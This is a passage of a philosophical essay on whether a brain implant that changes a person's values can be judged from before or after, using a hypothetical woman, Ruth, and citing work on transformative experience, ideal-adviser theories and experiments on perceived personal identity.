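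Someone facing a transformative choice doesn't know what the outcome will be like, so she can't assign it a value in an expected-utility calculation. She may also care about different things by the time the outcome arrives.

Getting an implant that only gave advice would hardly be a transformative experience at first, because Ruth already knows what it is like to get a reminder from her phone or a friend. Paul also says that people can simply try a new experience if it is easy to undo. Ruth could switch the software off, though she couldn't undo the surgery. An implant that stimulated her brain is a better candidate. *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience* (Tubig and Klein, 2024) argues that it is sometimes reasonable to see enhancement by brain stimulation as transformative.

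Even a stimulator might meet only half of Paul's definition. Ruth already knows what it is like to feel calm, so a device that kept her calm might teach her nothing new, but after a year she might care about different things. *Expanding transformative experience* (Carel and Kidd, 2019) argues that many transformative experiences arise gradually and cumulatively, and an implant that advised Ruth on several hundred small decisions might also change her in this way. A weak implant probably isn't transformative in Paul's strict sense when a surgeon first switches it on, but before the surgery Ruth still can't be sure what she will value in five years.

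Ruth could ask people who already have an implant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a thought experiment about a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe the experience. It would still be reasonable to look. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that people can often use similar experiences to estimate how much they would like a new one. Tubig and Klein mention people with exceptionally detailed memories of their own lives, some of whom struggle to move on from traumatic events because the memories stay fresh. Ruth would want to hear from them before getting an implant that kept reminding her of her last move.

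General figures would help her less if she were unusual. Suppose 90% of users are glad they had the operation, but only 40% of those who look after a parent are. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that someone who can't rule out belonging to an exceptional group doesn't know that the overall figure applies to her.

Ruth may not be able to tell, even from reliable testimony, whether her judgment would stay the same. A user who says she is glad she got the implant is judging by the values she has now, just as the vampires are. Ruth might learn more by asking users what they no longer care about.

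Paul's own suggestion is that Ruth ask herself whether she wants to discover who she would become. One objection is that this ignores other people with a stake in the choice, such as Ruth's mother, who didn't agree to it. Choosing this way would also make the earlier Ruth useless as a judge, because she would have approved every outcome in advance, including one in which she stopped caring about her mother.

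Edna Ullmann-Margalit, another philosopher, recommended approaching big decisions in small, reversible steps, as couples do when they live together before marrying. Ruth could use the same software on her phone for six months. She would learn a good deal about living with its advice, but nothing about stimulation.

### The better-informed adviser

A year after the operation, Ruth knows what living with the implant is like, and she may also be better informed. According to ideal-adviser theories, these are reasons to give her verdict more weight. In Peter Railton's version, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and fully rational version of her would want her to want. The adviser must recommend what suits the actual person, so a Ruth who knew every street in a new city would not need a map herself but would want the actual Ruth to carry one.

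This seems right about simple facts, such as how long the tram takes.

The philosopher Connie Rosati objected that full information might change the adviser too much. To compare all the lives open to her, the adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside, and learning that could alter her character. She might become a different person, or at least someone whose outlook the actual Ruth doesn't share. Her knowledge alone wouldn't give her authority over Ruth, so a defender of the theory has to explain why Ruth should listen to her. Paul's account strengthens the objection, because it implies that some of this information comes only through experiences that change what people care about.

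With a weak implant, Ruth would have changed less than Railton's adviser, so it would be easier to believe that she speaks for her earlier self. But she would also fall far short of the full information that was supposed to make her worth listening to.

It may help to ask whether her reasons would have persuaded her earlier self. The tram would have, and so would the discovery that her mother enjoys one long Sunday visit more than five hurried ones. "It just matters less to me now" would not, because it describes the change without giving a reason for it.

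This test is too strict for people who set out to change their values. The philosopher Agnes Callard discusses someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur but can't yet taste what connoisseurs enjoy. Callard thinks this person can act rationally on a provisional reason, even though she only dimly grasps what she is aiming at. If Ruth had told her surgeon that she wanted to depend less on being needed, the drop from 9 points to 4 that alarmed her aunt might mean the implant had done what Ruth asked.

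Ruth's satisfaction afterward is weak evidence by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses parents who must decide whether their deaf child should have a cochlear implant. Whichever they choose, the child may grow up unable to judge the value of the other life. Similarly, Ruth will be glad she moved if her mother counts for 4 points, but she would be glad she had stayed if her mother still counted for 9.

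### Different routes to a wiser self

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related standard for AI, called coherent extrapolated volition, under which a powerful AI system would aim at what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished they were. It would act where those improved wishes agreed. Applying this standard to one person means assuming there is a single answer to what Ruth would want after such improvements.

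There may be several answers, depending on the order in which Ruth learns things. Suppose the implant teaches her how lonely her mother's evenings are and how much Ruth would enjoy running a department. If she learns about the evenings first, the distance might count 12 points against the job, and she might barely listen to the news about the department. The total would be 6 + 5 − 12 − 4 = −5. If she learns about the department first, it might count 10 points instead of 5. When she hears about the evenings, she might think of hiring a companion for her mother and leave the distance at 9. The total would be 6 + 10 − 9 − 4 = +3.

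Ruth ends up with the same information on both routes, and she may make no reasoning mistakes on either, but she wants different things depending on the route she took. This could easily happen, because people interpret what they learn in light of what they already care about. Intelligence doesn't seem to prevent it, judging by the studies in which cleverer students were as biased towards their own side as anyone else.

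If every route led to the same values, the improved Ruth could fairly claim to know what the earlier Ruth would want on reflection. If they don't, whoever sets the order of the lessons partly determines which values she ends up with, and with an implant that would often be the developer. Ruth can't check whether the order matters, because she will only take one route. But a developer could randomly assign new users to receive the features in different orders and see whether the groups valued different things a year later.

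### What makes someone seem the same person

Experiments on how people make such judgments give some reason to doubt that Ruth's friends and relatives would be more impartial judges, even though they knew her before the operation and haven't had it themselves.

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked 148 Americans about Jim, an accountant whose surgeons replace part of his brain after a car accident. Each participant read either that Jim was mentally unchanged or that he had lost one mental capacity, then rated the statement that he was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

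| What Jim lost | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| Ability to recognise objects | 2.7 |
| Memories of his life | 3.7 |
| All his desires | 3.7 |
| Moral conscience | 4.8 |

Only the loss of his conscience moved the average past the midpoint of 4. In a later experiment, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much various changes would alter the friend's "true self", from 0% to 100%. Moral changes averaged 62%, compared with 38% for changes in basic cognition and 36% for changes in memory. Planning ahead and multitasking, which an implant might improve, scored 39% and 32%, while becoming selfish scored 63%. Observers would probably accept a cleverer Ruth as the same person, but might not if she seemed to have become selfish.

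Memories mattered more when they involved other people. When 209 participants rated pills that each removed one trait, losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53% and losing memories of commuting 22%. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory* describes a follow-up on real cognitive decline, in which people again seemed much the same to others unless their moral faculties were damaged.

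The direction of the change matters too. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) used the story of Gage, a railway worker who survived an iron rod through his head in 1848 and reportedly became much crueller. Half of 140 participants read about a kind man who became cruel, and the others about a cruel man who became kind. In a second experiment, another 140 people read an example from Parfit about a young Russian who makes his wife promise to hold him to his ideals. He later abandons his plan either to give his land to the peasants or to keep it. In a third experiment, from Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, a man whose character has changed after brain surgery asks a laboratory to destroy the data it collected about him earlier.

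| Story | Change for the worse | Change for the better |
|---|---|---|
| Railway worker | 3.26 | 2.61 |
| Russian landowner | 3.63 | 2.85 |
| Research volunteer | 3.80 | 2.77 |

On this scale, 1 means that he is the same person and 7 that he is someone else. Participants gave higher ratings when the man became worse, even though the two versions of each story described equally large changes. In the third experiment, the change for the worse also made them less willing to let him control his own data.

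The effect is modest. All six averages are below 4, so even the men who became worse still seemed, on average, to be the same person. Tobia also allows that "no longer Gage" may be a figure of speech, like "I'm not myself today". In Strohminger and Nichols's experiment about the old friend, moral changes for the better counted almost as much as changes for the worse. The seven changes for the worse, such as becoming cruel, averaged 65%, and the seven for the better, such as becoming generous, averaged 60%.

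Even a modest effect could mislead people about enhancement. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) cite experiments in which people assumed that another person's true self was morally good. Strohminger and Nichols add that whether people attribute a moral change to someone's true self depends on their own moral beliefs. Observers may therefore call an enhanced decision authentic because they approve of it. Tobia cites *Flowers for Algernon*, a novel in which surgery makes a mentally disabled man called Charlie highly intelligent before he declines again. Some critics see the first change as his true identity emerging and the second as a kind of death, though he ends up much as he began.

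The word "enhancement" can lead to the same mistake because it implies that the change is an improvement. Observers can guard against this by imagining an equally large change in the opposite direction and asking whether they would say the same about it.

Observers may also be influenced by how the person herself sees the change. In The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia’s “Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics”*, Jennifer Rowe's commentary suggests that people might be more willing to see the injured man as the same person if he embraced his new character. If so, Ruth's friends might accept her new values partly because she did, and their agreement would add little evidence beyond her own opinion.

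### Three verdicts on the job

The table shows three ways Ruth's year with the implant might have gone. In each, the earlier Ruth wanted the implant to help with facts and leave her values alone, and her aunt believes a daughter should live near her mother. The earlier Ruth's verdict is what she would say if someone could show her how the decision came about.

| Effect of the implant | Total for the job | Choice | Earlier Ruth | Later Ruth | Aunt |
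|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It finds the tram | +0.5 | Go | Same judgment | Same judgment | Changed |
| Distance from her mother counts 4, not 9 | +3 | Go | Changed | Same judgment | Changed |
| Distance from her mother counts 14, not 9 | −7 | Stay | Changed | Same judgment | Same judgment |

Ruth's values change by 5 points in both the second and third rows, but her aunt objects only to the change she dislikes. In the first row, her aunt mistakes a better-informed decision for a change of character. A colleague who had always urged Ruth to leave home would probably make different mistakes, and might say that the real Ruth had finally appeared in the second row. The later Ruth feels like herself in every row, so her verdict doesn't help to tell the rows apart.

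Only the earlier Ruth gets all three right, because in the table she is given the facts about what the implant did. In practice nobody can go back and ask her. It seems best to use the earlier Ruth's values as the standard, and to treat the later Ruth and the aunt as witnesses to whether Ruth's choices still meet it. The later Ruth can explain her reasons, and the aunt can report that Ruth used to visit most days and now comes once a fortnight, which is more useful than the aunt's opinion on whether Ruth is still herself.

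Ruth could make this easier by writing down, before the operation, which changes she would accept. She might not mind becoming more ambitious, but might want someone to tell her if she stopped ringing her mother.

This standard can show that Ruth's judgment has changed without showing that it has become worse. It also doesn't give the earlier Ruth the right to make the decision, since the later one is a competent adult who will have to live with it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would give both of them a say by taking a weighted average of the values a person holds at different times. If Ruth knew before the operation that her score for the job would go from −2 to +3, and gave her present values a weight of *w*, the average would be

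−2*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 − 5*w*

She should then plan to take the job if *w* is below 60%. Paul objects that this treats a person's future self like somebody else whose vote needs counting. The calculation also assumes that a point is worth the same to the earlier and later Ruth. If each of the later Ruth's points were worth two of the earlier one's, the cut-off would rise to 75%. Nor does the calculation determine what *w* should be, and Ruth might well choose a different figure after the operation.
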